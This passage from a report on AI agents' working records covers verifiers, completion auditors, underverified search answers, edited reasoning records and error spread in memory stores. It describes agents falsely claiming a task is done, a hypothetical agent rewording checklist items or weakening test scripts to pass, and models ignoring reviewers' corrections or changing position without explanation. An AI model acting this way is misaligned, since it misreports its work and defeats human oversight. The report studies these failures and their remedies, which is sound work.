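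The verifier first judges an outcome from screenshots and the text on the screen. When the outcome depends on something a screenshot can't show, such as the saved contents of a file, the verifier can request one of seven fixed kinds of read-only check. A clear result from the check overrides the first judgment. In one task, the actor seemed to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and kept the outcome pending until a later check located the image on disk. If the verifier itself fails, the outcome stays unverified.

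Once the planner declares the task done and the verifier's list also shows it as done, a completion auditor makes a final check. It gets the user's request, recent screenshots and the evidence that the verifier accepted, but none of the planner's reasoning. It is told to try to refute the approval.

In one task, the agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done after filling eight. The auditor rejected the claim, then accepted the table once the agent had filled in all 21 cities. A single agent without this check left 19 cells blank and pasted a search query into another.

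A script could have counted the filled cells just as well, but someone would have had to think of writing one for this task. The auditor worked from the request, so it didn't need a check written in advance. This case is only an illustration, and a test of the verifier on 354 runs gives better evidence. The benchmark's own checker supplied the correct verdicts. The verifier accepted 81% of the runs that had succeeded, compared with 67% for a version that saw only screenshots.

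Wu and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines this 81% (the recall, *R*) with the precision *P*, the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded. The formula is F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), and solving it for *P* gives

*P* = F1 × *R* ÷ (2*R* − F1) = 0.76 × 0.81 ÷ (1.62 − 0.76) ≈ 0.72

About 28% of the runs that the verifier accepted as finished had therefore failed, and the same calculation gives about 27% for the screenshot version. The additional checks made the verifier much less likely to reject good work but didn't reduce the share of accepted runs that had failed.

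In a separate review of 83 failed runs, Wu and colleagues attributed 30% mainly to the verifier. The most common type of failure was a mistake about the state of the task, such as accepting weak evidence or missing that a later action had undone an item already ticked. By default, the verifier and the auditor run on the same model as the planner, so all three may misread a screen in the same way.

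### Answers with unchecked conditions

A question with several conditions is a small checklist. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to find a trial that enrolled over 500 people, lasted at least a year and had public funding. The agent may find one that meets the first two conditions and answer without looking up the funding, though the answer may still be correct.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, took 215 questions with at least three independent conditions from five existing benchmarks and gave them to a range of search agents. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, went through each run and kept a ledger that the agent didn't see. For every candidate answer and condition, it recorded whether the search results satisfied the condition, refuted it or left it unknown. It also recorded whether the agent had affirmed the condition, denied it or not addressed it. An answer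 *a* to a question with conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ is *underverified* if

evidence(*a*, *C*ᵢ) ≠ satisfied, for at least one *i*

Human annotators judged the detection of underverified answers to be 93% accurate. Ko and colleagues then sorted the failures into four patterns, which can occur together in one run.

| Pattern | Evidence for the condition | What the agent does | Likely mark on the agent's own checklist |
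|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Says the condition holds | A tick with nothing behind it |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Fails to reject the candidate | A tick or a blank, despite evidence against it |
| Stagnation | Unknown | Makes no progress over the last three steps, then stops | An item still open |
| Premature exit | Unknown | Never addresses the condition | A blank |

The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. The rate was over 90% for three of the other agents. Some underverified answers were still correct (19.1% for Tongyi DeepResearch), so a test that only compared answers with a key would not have shown that their checking was unfinished.

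Tongyi DeepResearch exited prematurely in 33% of cases, compared with 55% for a simpler agent using the smaller gpt-oss-20b model. But it made bare assertions in 20% of cases, compared with 7% for the simpler agent. Ko and colleagues suggest that it addresses more of the conditions because it searches for longer, but still settles on an answer without enough evidence. On a checklist, that would mean fewer blanks and more unsupported ticks. The fuller checklist could mislead an auditor more, because blanks are easy to see.

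Ko and colleagues then tried showing agents the state of the evidence as the agents worked, using a tool they call LiveLedger. After each step, a model updated the status of every condition and added the list to the agent's context.

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| The same, forced to search for longer | 41.3% | 52.9% |
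| The same, with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Standard agent, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |

Searching longer reduced underverified answers almost as much as the list did, but it took about 27 more turns and hardly improved accuracy. With the list, the agents considered more candidates and needed fewer turns. The list helped the 120b agent a lot, but it helped Tongyi DeepResearch, the best of the three agents, only a little.

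The fall from 76.3% to 49.8% may slightly overstate the improvement. The same model did the searching, updated the list and later judged whether each condition had support, so it could have counted evidence it misread as support throughout. The gain in correct answers is more convincing because a different model, GPT-5, graded them. All of the agents tested use open-weight models, and the strongest current systems may leave fewer conditions unchecked.

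*DoGBench* (2026) cites similar evidence from other research. In a benchmark called SeekBench, search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Other work it cites suggests that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for the fact that would decide the question.

### Who writes the list

An agent can do every check on a list properly and still miss whatever the list omits. The checklist in the trial review requires the agent to compare the table with the results section of each report. It has no item for appendices or for reports that describe two trials, so every item can pass even if the table is missing a row. If the agent wrote the list itself, it probably left those items out because it hadn't thought of them, and it would be unlikely to think of them while doing the work.

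Anthropic's engineer kept the planner partly because, without it, the generator started building straight from the user's request and produced an application with fewer features. A checklist based on that smaller plan would have been easier to complete. The planner can also be wrong, so the engineer told it to avoid technical detail, where a mistake would spread to everything built from the specification. The contracts supplied that detail later, but the generator proposed them and another Claude agent approved them. A person who knows the subject could read 27 criteria in a few minutes and might notice something both agents had missed.

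StructAgent handles omissions by having its auditor consult the original request. The auditor's instructions describe the verifier's tests as "ONE LLM's guess at success" and say to trust the request if the two conflict. The hospital group could do the same by giving a second agent the review protocol along with the checklist.

The wording of criteria also affects the work itself when the worker can read them. In Anthropic's experiments with page design, an engineer told two agents that "the best designs are museum quality", and the pages began to look alike.

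An agent that can edit the checklist can reword an item to make it easier to pass. Suppose it has opened 31 reports when it reaches the item "participant numbers compared in all 40 reports". It can open the other nine or mark the item as failed, but it can also change the wording to "compared in all reports opened" and truthfully mark it as passed. An auditor who sees only the final version has no reason to object. If a script determines whether an item passes, the agent can weaken the script instead, which is harder to spot because the item's wording stays the same.

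Anthropic's rule against editing tests addresses both problems, as long as the agents follow it. StructAgent stops the planner and actor from marking outcomes, but its verifier can rewrite the test attached to an outcome, so an auditor would need to check those changes too. The simplest protection is to keep a copy of the original list and scripts where the agent can't edit it, and compare it with the agent's version at the end.

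Some changes to a checklist item are legitimate. For example, if a journal has retracted one of the 40 reports, the count in the item should be 39. The agent can propose the new wording and give its reason, keep the old item visible, and leave the new one unticked until someone else has approved the change. Whoever approves it also has to check that the agent's conclusion accounts for the change.

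## If someone corrects the record, does the model's conclusion change?

Suppose the protocol for the trial review requires a trial to meet at least six of eight quality items to be included in the main analysis. The agent marks six items as met for trial 9 and includes it. A reviewer then finds that the report doesn't account for patients who dropped out, changes that item to "not met" and asks the agent to finish the analysis. Trial 9 now meets only five items, so the agent should leave it out. If the agent includes it anyway, the correction has had no effect on which trials are analyzed.

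Much of the case for keeping working records depends on the model changing its conclusion when someone corrects the record, as it does in Rosen and Rosen's telehealth example. But in experiments, models often keep their old answer after someone edits the record.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and determining it

The six marks for trial 9 agree with the decision to include it, but the agent may have either counted the marks and applied the threshold, or decided from the report that the trial was good and then filled in marks to match. The files would look the same either way, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether changing a mark will change the decision.

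Agreement is also a poor guide to what an answer depends on inside a model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of five open models when they answered directly and when they answered after written reasoning. They used a tool that splits this activity into features, which they treat as concepts. The two kinds of run shared many concepts, but removing the shared ones sometimes made the answer much less likely and sometimes had almost no effect. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the baseline.

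Researchers first studied dependence by editing chains of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and looked at whether the answer changed. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the effect of a single step. They replace it with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and calculate

influence of a step = log *p*(original answer, given the original steps) − log *p*(original answer, given the altered steps)

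A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. Three small models averaged only 0.03 to 0.09 on yes-or-no questions that required combining general facts. Swaroop and colleagues then trained the models on cases where a replacement had disrupted the reasoning, which raised these scores by a factor of 4 to 18. Accuracy mostly held up, though one model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 50% to 41%.

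An irrelevant fact should make the old answer less likely, but it doesn't imply any particular new one. A reviewer who changes a mark for trial 9 expects a specific result. Testing whether the model produces that result requires tasks in which the record determines the answer.

### The protocol of *Breaking the Chain*

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose four such tasks. Each has an input *X*, a record *M*, a decision *Y* and a fixed rule *C* that computes the decision from the record. For trial 9, *X* is the report, *M* is the eight marks, *Y* is "include" or "exclude", and *C* is "include if at least six items are met". The test has four steps:

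1. The model reads *X* and writes *M* and *Y*.
2. If *M* is wrong, the researchers replace it with the correct record. If *M* is right, they alter it so that the rule gives a different decision. Either way, the new record is *M*′.
3. The model gets *X* again, with *M*′ inserted as the start of its own reply, and writes only a new decision, *Y*′.
4. Software compares *Y*′ with *C*(*M*′).

One of the tasks is grading chemistry answers. The rule adds up the weights of the items that the student's answer satisfies:

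*C*(*M*) = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₈*m*₈

Here *m* is 1 for an item marked true and 0 for one marked false, and every weight *w* is 1. In one case, a student had to explain why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item on how potential energy relates to ionisation energy from true to false. This lowered the grade under the rule to 6, and the model also answered 6. (If that item had a weight of 2, the grade should have fallen from 8 to 6.) The student's answer had not changed and still deserved a 7, so the test measures whether the model's grade follows the record, not whether the grade is correct.

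For *N* cases, the scores are:

consistency before editing = (cases where *Y* = *C*(*M*)) ÷ *N*

intervention faithfulness = (cases where *Y*′ = *C*(*M*′)) ÷ *N*

consistency before and after = (cases where both hold) ÷ *N*

gap = consistency before editing − consistency before and after

*Intervention faithfulness* is how often a model's conclusion changes as it should when someone edits its record. Suppose a model grades 100 answers, and 80 of the grades match their rubrics, so consistency before editing is 0.80. Someone then edits the rubrics. The model's grades match the new rubrics in 50 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the other 20, so intervention faithfulness is 0.60. Only 50 grades match both before and after editing, so consistency before and after is 0.50. The gap between 0.80 and 0.50 represents the 30 cases in which the grade matched the rubric until someone edited it.

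The other three tasks use different kinds of record.

| Task | Input | Record | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | A student's answer | 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip items | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking | A claim with explanations | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking claims about tables | A statement and a table | A query to run on the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
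| Predicting a program's output | A short function and an input | The value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | 788 |

The study used twelve open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### How often the answer followed the edit

These are averages over the twelve models, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last column gives the share of initially consistent answers that also matched the edited record.

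| Task | Consistent before editing | Consistent before and after | Gap | Kept up with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 46% | 18 points | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 46% | 24 points | 65% |
| Claims about tables | 29% | 22% | 7 points | 75% |
| Program output | 46% | 23% | 24 points | 49% |

Somov and colleagues put the average gap on three of the tasks at around 18 to 23 points, close to these figures. The small gap for claims about tables offers limited reassurance, because a gap can't be larger than the consistency a model starts with. On this task, most answers didn't match the model's own query even before anyone edited it. One small Llama model scored zero throughout, so it had no gap.

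Larger models did better at grading, where finding the grade requires judging each item in the student's answer and adding up the points. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of only 6 points. On program output, the trend among the Qwen models was nearly the reverse. The gap was 13 points for the smallest and 58 for the largest, Qwen3-235B, whose consistency was 0.74 before editing but only 0.16 when measured both before and after. A model that can compute a short function's output directly has little need for the trace (the line-by-line record of values).

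In fact-checking, models could also often reach a verdict from the claim and the explanations alone, and they often kept that verdict when the checklist changed. They judged 82% of claims correctly with no checklist, compared with 59% when they had to fill one in first.

Most models followed harmful edits more often than corrections. This is surprising, since a corrected record agrees with the input while a harmful edit contradicts it. Reviewers mostly make corrections, so a score that pools both kinds of edit will usually overestimate how often a model follows a reviewer's edits.

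The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested corrections only on records the model had got wrong, and harmful edits only on records it had got right. The first group probably contains harder cases, in which the model had misread the input and could misread it again when deciding. The difference in rates may therefore reflect how hard the cases were as well as whether the edit was correct or harmful. But a reviewer's corrections will also fall mostly on cases the model found hard, so the low rate for corrections is still a useful warning.

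### Tools, instructions and training

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The most successful took the final step away from the model. In the grading task, the model still filled in the rubric, but then had to pass its true and false marks to a tool that calculated the grade. Most of the remaining gaps across eight models were then below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, which had trouble writing a correct tool call and had gaps of 26 and 18 points.

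The size of the improvement is uncertain because the gaps without the tool differ between this experiment and the main results. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, for example, the gap was 63 points in one and 41 in the other. With the tool, it was at most 3 points.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. One version of the prompt warned that someone might have altered the record and told the model to give the record priority. A more forceful version called the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". On fact-checking, the forceful version raised before-and-after consistency from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. Qwen3-235B's consistency rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on grading but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on fact-checking. Its fact-checking accuracy also dropped to zero, even though there are only two possible verdicts. This suggests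 the model had stopped giving verdicts in a form the software could read, so its low consistency score may have little to do with ignoring the record.

The third remedy was preference training, which used pairs of responses to teach the model to favour the one that followed the edited record over the one that kept the original answer. Qwen-3 8B's consistency before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on program output. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points on program output, where its scores varied a lot between training runs, and 3 points or fewer on the other tasks.

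On fact-checking, the training made Qwen-3 8B much more accurate (from 63% to 92%), and the model's verdicts agreed with its own checklists more often (from 72% to 93%). But its consistency before and after a correction slipped from 0.31 to 0.29. A reviewer who looked only at finished checklists and verdicts would have thought the training a clear success, even though corrections would have worked no better than before.

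### Could the models not calculate, or did they ignore the record?

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational". On this view, models try to follow the edited record but make mistakes in working out what it implies, and the tool helps by doing that step for them. This is plausible for small models on the grading task, where the model had to write the grade immediately after the edited rubric and could not first count the items in text.

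Inability to do the computation is a much less plausible explanation when large models predict a program's output. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as *y* and returns twice *y*. For an input of 3, the trace ends with *y* = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers change the trace to *y* = 7, so the answer should be 14. A model that can run the whole function can surely double 7, so if it still answers 8, it has probably gone back to the code instead of using the trace. Somov and colleagues also attribute the failure on this task to "active bypass rather than computational inability".

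The tool experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from substituting its own answer. The model only has to copy the record into the tool call, so a small gap shows only that it can pass on an edited record intact, not that it would reach the right conclusion from that record unaided. Many conclusions in a real review also have no rule that a tool could apply.

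Another experiment suggests that a model follows an edit more easily when it can write out the remaining steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, so that it couldn't know the answers from training. When they changed the name in one step and let the model continue, it reached the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases.

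They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at the same step with activity from a run in which the step had a different name. This produced the predicted answer in only 76.9% of cases. They therefore treat the text-editing result as an upper limit on how far the model's original answer depended on the step, since a model may reread the altered text and adapt to it. A reviewer who only wants a correction to take effect needs the text-editing figure, because reviewers edit text, while an auditor asking how the model reached its original conclusion needs the 76.9% figure.

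### When a model should resist an edit

*Breaking the Chain* tested older open models, with Qwen 3's built-in reasoning switched off. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, could have more chance to notice an edit and work through its consequences, but they also have more chance to reject it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through problems that all of them had solved. They inserted false steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text, then let each model continue. The models usually recovered and gave the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" and checking again. The recovery could be expensive, with some interruptions making the reasoning more than three times as long.

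Von Recum and colleagues count this as robustness, whereas *Breaking the Chain* would count it as a failure to follow the record. Both views are reasonable, because a model should resist a false edit and accept a true correction. All the reasoning that von Recum and colleagues interrupted had led to correct answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether these models would resist correction as strongly when they were wrong.

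A model that rejects an edit should at least give its reasons. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They judged the model faithful if the argument influenced its reasoning or answer and the model never changed position without explaining why. Twelve open reasoning models failed this test in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they changed position without an explanation. They passed least often on code (24% of cases) and most often on legal questions (70%). In two model families, adding reinforcement learning to earlier training lowered the pass rate by 10 to 14 points. Han and colleagues suspect that the usual rewards check the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning leads to that answer.

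Such tests are hard to run on closed models. The provider's service may check whether the reasoning has been altered, and when Han and colleagues put the flawed argument in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing. Working records are easier to test because they are ordinary files that a reviewer can edit no matter which model reads them.

### Edited records in agents

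Agents read more than a rubric and an input, and the other text may weaken the effect of a correction. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move log files to an archive but leave locked ones alone. When the researchers changed only the statements about locks in its finished reasoning, its decision about whether to move the file changed in just one case. When they swapped in whole passages of reasoning written for a case where the file was unlocked, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with one model and 41 of 104 with the other.

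The altered fact seems to have mattered less than the plan that followed it. Similarly, if a reviewer changes trial 9's quality mark but leaves the ledger entry "Trial 9: good quality, include in main analysis", the agent may act on the entry.

An accurate table didn't solve the problem either. Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent the correct state of every file immediately before it had to act, without letting it reason first. With the table, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file still targeted a locked one, compared with 49% without the table and 6% after its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 16% with the table, 40% without it and 4% after its own reasoning. An agent should therefore work through a corrected record again before it acts, rather than just have it in its context.

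There is some evidence from stronger models. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use notes from earlier tasks, with models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Disrupting detailed histories of past attempts usually made the agents less successful. Scrambling short summaries of lessons, or replacing them with meaningless symbols, made little difference, even in a system that had no detailed histories.

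This measures success at the task, not whether a particular edit led to a particular decision. Many of the summaries were also vague, and Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason agents made so little use of them. An entry such as "trial 9, dropouts not accounted for" is much more specific, so these results may understate how well a reviewer's corrections would work.

An agent's plan partly influences what it does. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent had one of several plans or none. The agents solved more problems with a standard plan, and they departed from it less when reminded of it during the run. They did worse with a poor plan than with none. A reviewer who edits an agent's plan may therefore need to repeat the change later in the run, and should be fairly sure it is an improvement.

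### Telling the agent which source takes precedence

Current coding agents can also follow a written file too closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small projects, built so that the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might ask for progress messages through Python's print command when every module used a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

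The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code did so even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Xu and Wu say this happens because the harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool results so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

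Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to give the existing code precedence and report any inconsistencies. Agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, up from 4.2%, and reported conflicts in every run.

This experiment suggests that newer agents respond well to a clear statement of which source takes priority, which the older models in *Breaking the Chain* did only sometimes. However, it used an instruction file rather than a working record, and nobody corrected a fact. In the trial review, the agent would open both the corrected table and the 40 reports through tool calls, so neither would count as an instruction. The reviewer could make the correction an instruction by sending a message: "I have changed the dropout item for trial 9. Use my value, and tell me if you think it is wrong."

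Telling the agent what was corrected is safer than telling it that the record is always right, because the second instruction would also make it follow its own remaining mistakes and any unauthorized edits. It also helps to ask the agent to report any disagreement with the correction, since reviewers make mistakes and the agent may have read a passage that the reviewer missed.

### Computing the conclusion from the record

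When a rule determines the conclusion, the most dependable way to make the conclusion follow the record is to have ordinary code compute it. For trial 9, a short script can read the eight marks and include the trial if at least six are met. The harness should run the script after every change to the file and put the result into the final report. The model can still write the surrounding text, but the script decides which trials to include, so the decision takes the reviewer's correction into account.

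Designers of benchmarks already divide the work this way when they use models as judges. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday questions, a model marks each requirement *r* as passed (*y* = 1) or failed (*y* = 0). People have given each requirement a weight *w*, and a formula does the rest:

score = (sum of *w*ᵣ*y*ᵣ over all requirements) ÷ (sum of *w*ᵣ over all requirements)

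If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the report fails only the second requirement, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Someone who changes that mark to a pass knows the score will become 1.

Rules can also cover exceptions. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark of health and sports coaching, uses three model judges to score each response and combines their scores in fixed steps. If a judge finds that a response crosses a safety line, it enters a penalty value such as −10, which triggers a separate override and is not subtracted from the score. The trial review could use a similar override to exclude a retracted trial regardless of its quality score.

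When code makes the conclusion follow the record, mistakes in the record carry over to the conclusion. In *Breaking the Chain*, average accuracy was lower with the tool on three of the four tasks, falling from 49% to 28% on claims about tables, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on program output. Without the tool, the model had probably reached some right answers by bypassing a faulty record. The hospital group might accept more wrong answers at first because a reviewer can find the mistakes in the record and fix them, but this only helps if somebody does check the record.

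Written claims such as "the drug worked better in larger trials" still require judgment. For these, the group could give a fresh session the corrected record without the old conclusion or any plans based on it, much as Diehl and Lim's system withholds earlier conclusions from its final call. The session can't copy a conclusion it hasn't seen, though it may still misread the table.

Before relying on corrections of this kind, the group could run a small version of the *Breaking the Chain* test. Someone would swap the results of the large and small trials in a copy of the table, then ask the agent for its conclusion, which should reverse. If the agent still reports that the drug worked better in larger trials, the reviewer will have to rewrite the conclusion by hand after each correction.

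## What happens when later instances rely on the record?

Suppose nobody corrects the number of participants for trial 31, so the extraction table still gives 121 instead of 112. A week later, the hospital group asks which trials had at least 120 participants. A new session reads the table and adds a ledger entry that lists trial 31 among 14 large trials. A third session compares these trials with the rest and writes that the drug works better in large trials. Neither of the later sessions opened report 31, because the table is meant to save sessions from rereading the reports.

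If a reviewer now changes 121 to 112, the two later entries stay as they are. Neither contains the number 121, so searching the ledger for it won't find them.

### How an error outlives its first entry

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a stored error can spread. In the simpler one, a later session retrieves the faulty entry and acts on it. In the other, which the paper calls error reproduction, a further session records the error again from the history of those actions, perhaps without ever seeing the original entry.

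Suppose an export from a trial registry fails once, and the agent writes: "The export tool is broken. Copy the records by hand." The next ten sessions follow the note. Their histories contain ten successes by hand and none with the export tool, so a later session that reviews them for lessons will probably write that copying by hand is the reliable method. Deleting the first note no longer helps much, because the ten histories and the new lesson are still there.

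Cleaning up a bad entry also requires removing or rechecking the later entries that relied on it. To find them, the harness needs to store, with each new entry, the identifiers of the older entries that were in the model's context at the time. This list doesn't prove that an older entry influenced the new one, but a reviewer can use it to find the entries to check.

Wang and colleagues kept lists of this kind in six settings. They flagged a stored lesson as suspect if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. This is consistent with error reproduction but is weak evidence for it, because a lesson may look bad if agents retrieve it for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't give the number of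 lessons in each group.

Harmful goals can persist in the same way, since a goal written in an agent's notes can influence many later sessions.

### A store that only grows

In an append-only store, software can add entries but not change or remove them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent keeps reading from such a store and adding its own answers.

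In the main experiment, the store starts with ten entries about an invented company. One gives the correct figure and nine give the same figure with one digit wrong. At each of a run's 150 steps, software shows the model eight entries picked at random, the model answers a plain question about the company, and the software adds the answer to the store. Nobody warns the model that entries may be wrong.

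The *false share* is the number of false entries *F* divided by the total number *n*. Each step changes it in one of two ways:

after a false answer: (*F* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

after a true answer: *F* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The model affects the outcome only through its *copying probability*, the chance that it gives a false answer when a given number of the eight entries are false. The two runs below use the same model, Gemma 3 27B, but different invented companies.

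| Step | Run A: false entries shown | Run A: answer | Run A: false share | Run B: false entries shown | Run B: answer | Run B: false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | True | 9/11 (82%) | 7 of 8 | False | 10/11 (91%) |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | True | 9/12 (75%) | 7 of 8 | False | 11/12 (92%) |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | False | 10/13 (77%) | 8 of 8 | False | 12/13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | True | 10/14 (71%) | 7 of 8 | False | 13/14 (93%) |
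| 21 | 4 of 8 | True | 10/31 (32%) | 8 of 8 | False | 30/31 (97%) |
| 150 | 2 of 8 | True | 11/160 (7%) | 8 of 8 | False | 159/160 (99%) |

At the first step of both runs, the model saw eight entries, seven of them false. In run A, it gave a true answer, and each true answer made it more likely that the next eight entries would include a true one. In run B, it never gave a true answer, and the store ended with 159 false entries and the one correct entry it had started with.

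Across 220 runs with five small open models, 173 ended with a false share of 51% or more, 39 with 31% or less, and only eight in between. To check that the counting hadn't produced this split, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a weighted coin that ignored the store. With a 30% chance of a false answer, 113 of 300 runs ended between those two ranges. The split therefore comes from feedback, because a model that reads more false entries is more likely to add another.

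A store that starts out mostly correct can also become mostly false. This happened in 10 of the 20 runs in which Gemma started with one false entry in ten. The final share of false entries averaged 46% across the 20 runs, but no single run ended near that figure.

A rough calculation shows when a rare falsehood will spread. Suppose 1% of the entries in a large store are false. A set of eight will contain a false entry about 8% of the time. If the model copies a lone false entry with probability *c*, then about 8% × *c* of new entries will be false. The false share therefore rises if *c* is more than 1/8 and falls if it is less. For example, about 1.6% of new entries are false when *c* is 0.2, and 0.4% when it is 0.05. This threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs that used real facts.

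Even when most of a store is false, repeated queries can also turn up true answers that a single query misses. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered 13% to 23% of questions correctly on one try. When they answered each question eight times, with a new random set of entries each time, at least one answer was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. An auditor can therefore ask the same question several times and look up the source whenever the answers differ.

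### When to verify, and what labels add

Chen and colleagues then gave each run 15 verified entries, which were always true, and varied only the timing. With all 15 at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false. The figure was 33% with the entries spread evenly, 40% with all of them at the end, and 47% in runs without verified entries. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the schedules ranked in the same order in an experiment with 220 runs per schedule and more verified entries.

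Early verification works better partly because the store is still small. If nine of a store's ten entries are false, adding fifteen true entries lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (9/25). If the fifteen are added after another 135 false answers, the share falls only from about 99% (144/145) to 90% (144/160). True entries added early also change what the model reads at every later step. The hospital group therefore has a reason to check the first few trials closely before the agent builds on them, even if it also plans to check a random sample at the end.

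Labelling each entry with its source was much less dependable. The labels made some models far less likely to copy falsehoods and others more likely, and they lowered the false share in only two of five models. A label such as "written by the agent" is a poor guide to accuracy when the agent's entries are only as good as the ones it read. In a test that varied the labels' accuracy, accurate labels gave cleaner stores than scrambled ones in all five models, and scrambled labels gave cleaner stores than misleading ones. A label like "checked against page 4 of the report" would therefore be useful for the trial review if someone had made that check.

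One large limit of these results is that most of the facts were synthetic, so the models had no knowledge of their own to check the store against. Models copied a unanimous falsehood every time for the invented companies. For the capitals of real countries and regions, they copied it about 71% of the time for the places they knew least and 41% for those they knew best. An agent reading a new trial report is closer to the synthetic case, since it can't know the participant numbers from training.

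The other limit is the retrieval method, since many real systems rank entries by how similar they are to the question instead of picking them at random. When one entry in ten was false at the start, ranking by similarity reduced the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, every run ended mostly false. The ranking returned the same eight entries at every step, so new answers hardly affected what the model read, and the store moved towards whichever kind of entry, true or false, was in the majority at the start.

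The models were also fairly old. The two strongest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Both started with 90% of entries false, and most entries were still false at the end of all 20 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs and 14 of 20 GPT-4o runs. It is unclear how often this would happen with current models. This store showed later sessions both old and new entries, and a ledger that hides superseded entries would be safer.

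### Checking an entry before storing it

An obvious defence is to test each entry before it goes into the store. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a model rate from 0 to 1 how well the available evidence supports a candidate fact. They repeat this five times and take the average:

support = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) ÷ 5

The software stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Suppose the model has the sentence from report 31 that gives 112 participants. It might rate the entry "112 participants" at 1, 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.8, an average of 0.94. It might rate "121 participants" at 0, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.06, so the software would store only the first entry.

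Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets of facts that were half correct and half wrong. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Evidence for the check | False share of stored test facts | Correct facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | The source text | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long conversations | Memory that already held the correct facts | 34.1% | 58% |
| Conversations about personal details | Memory that already held the correct facts | 36.7% | 93% |

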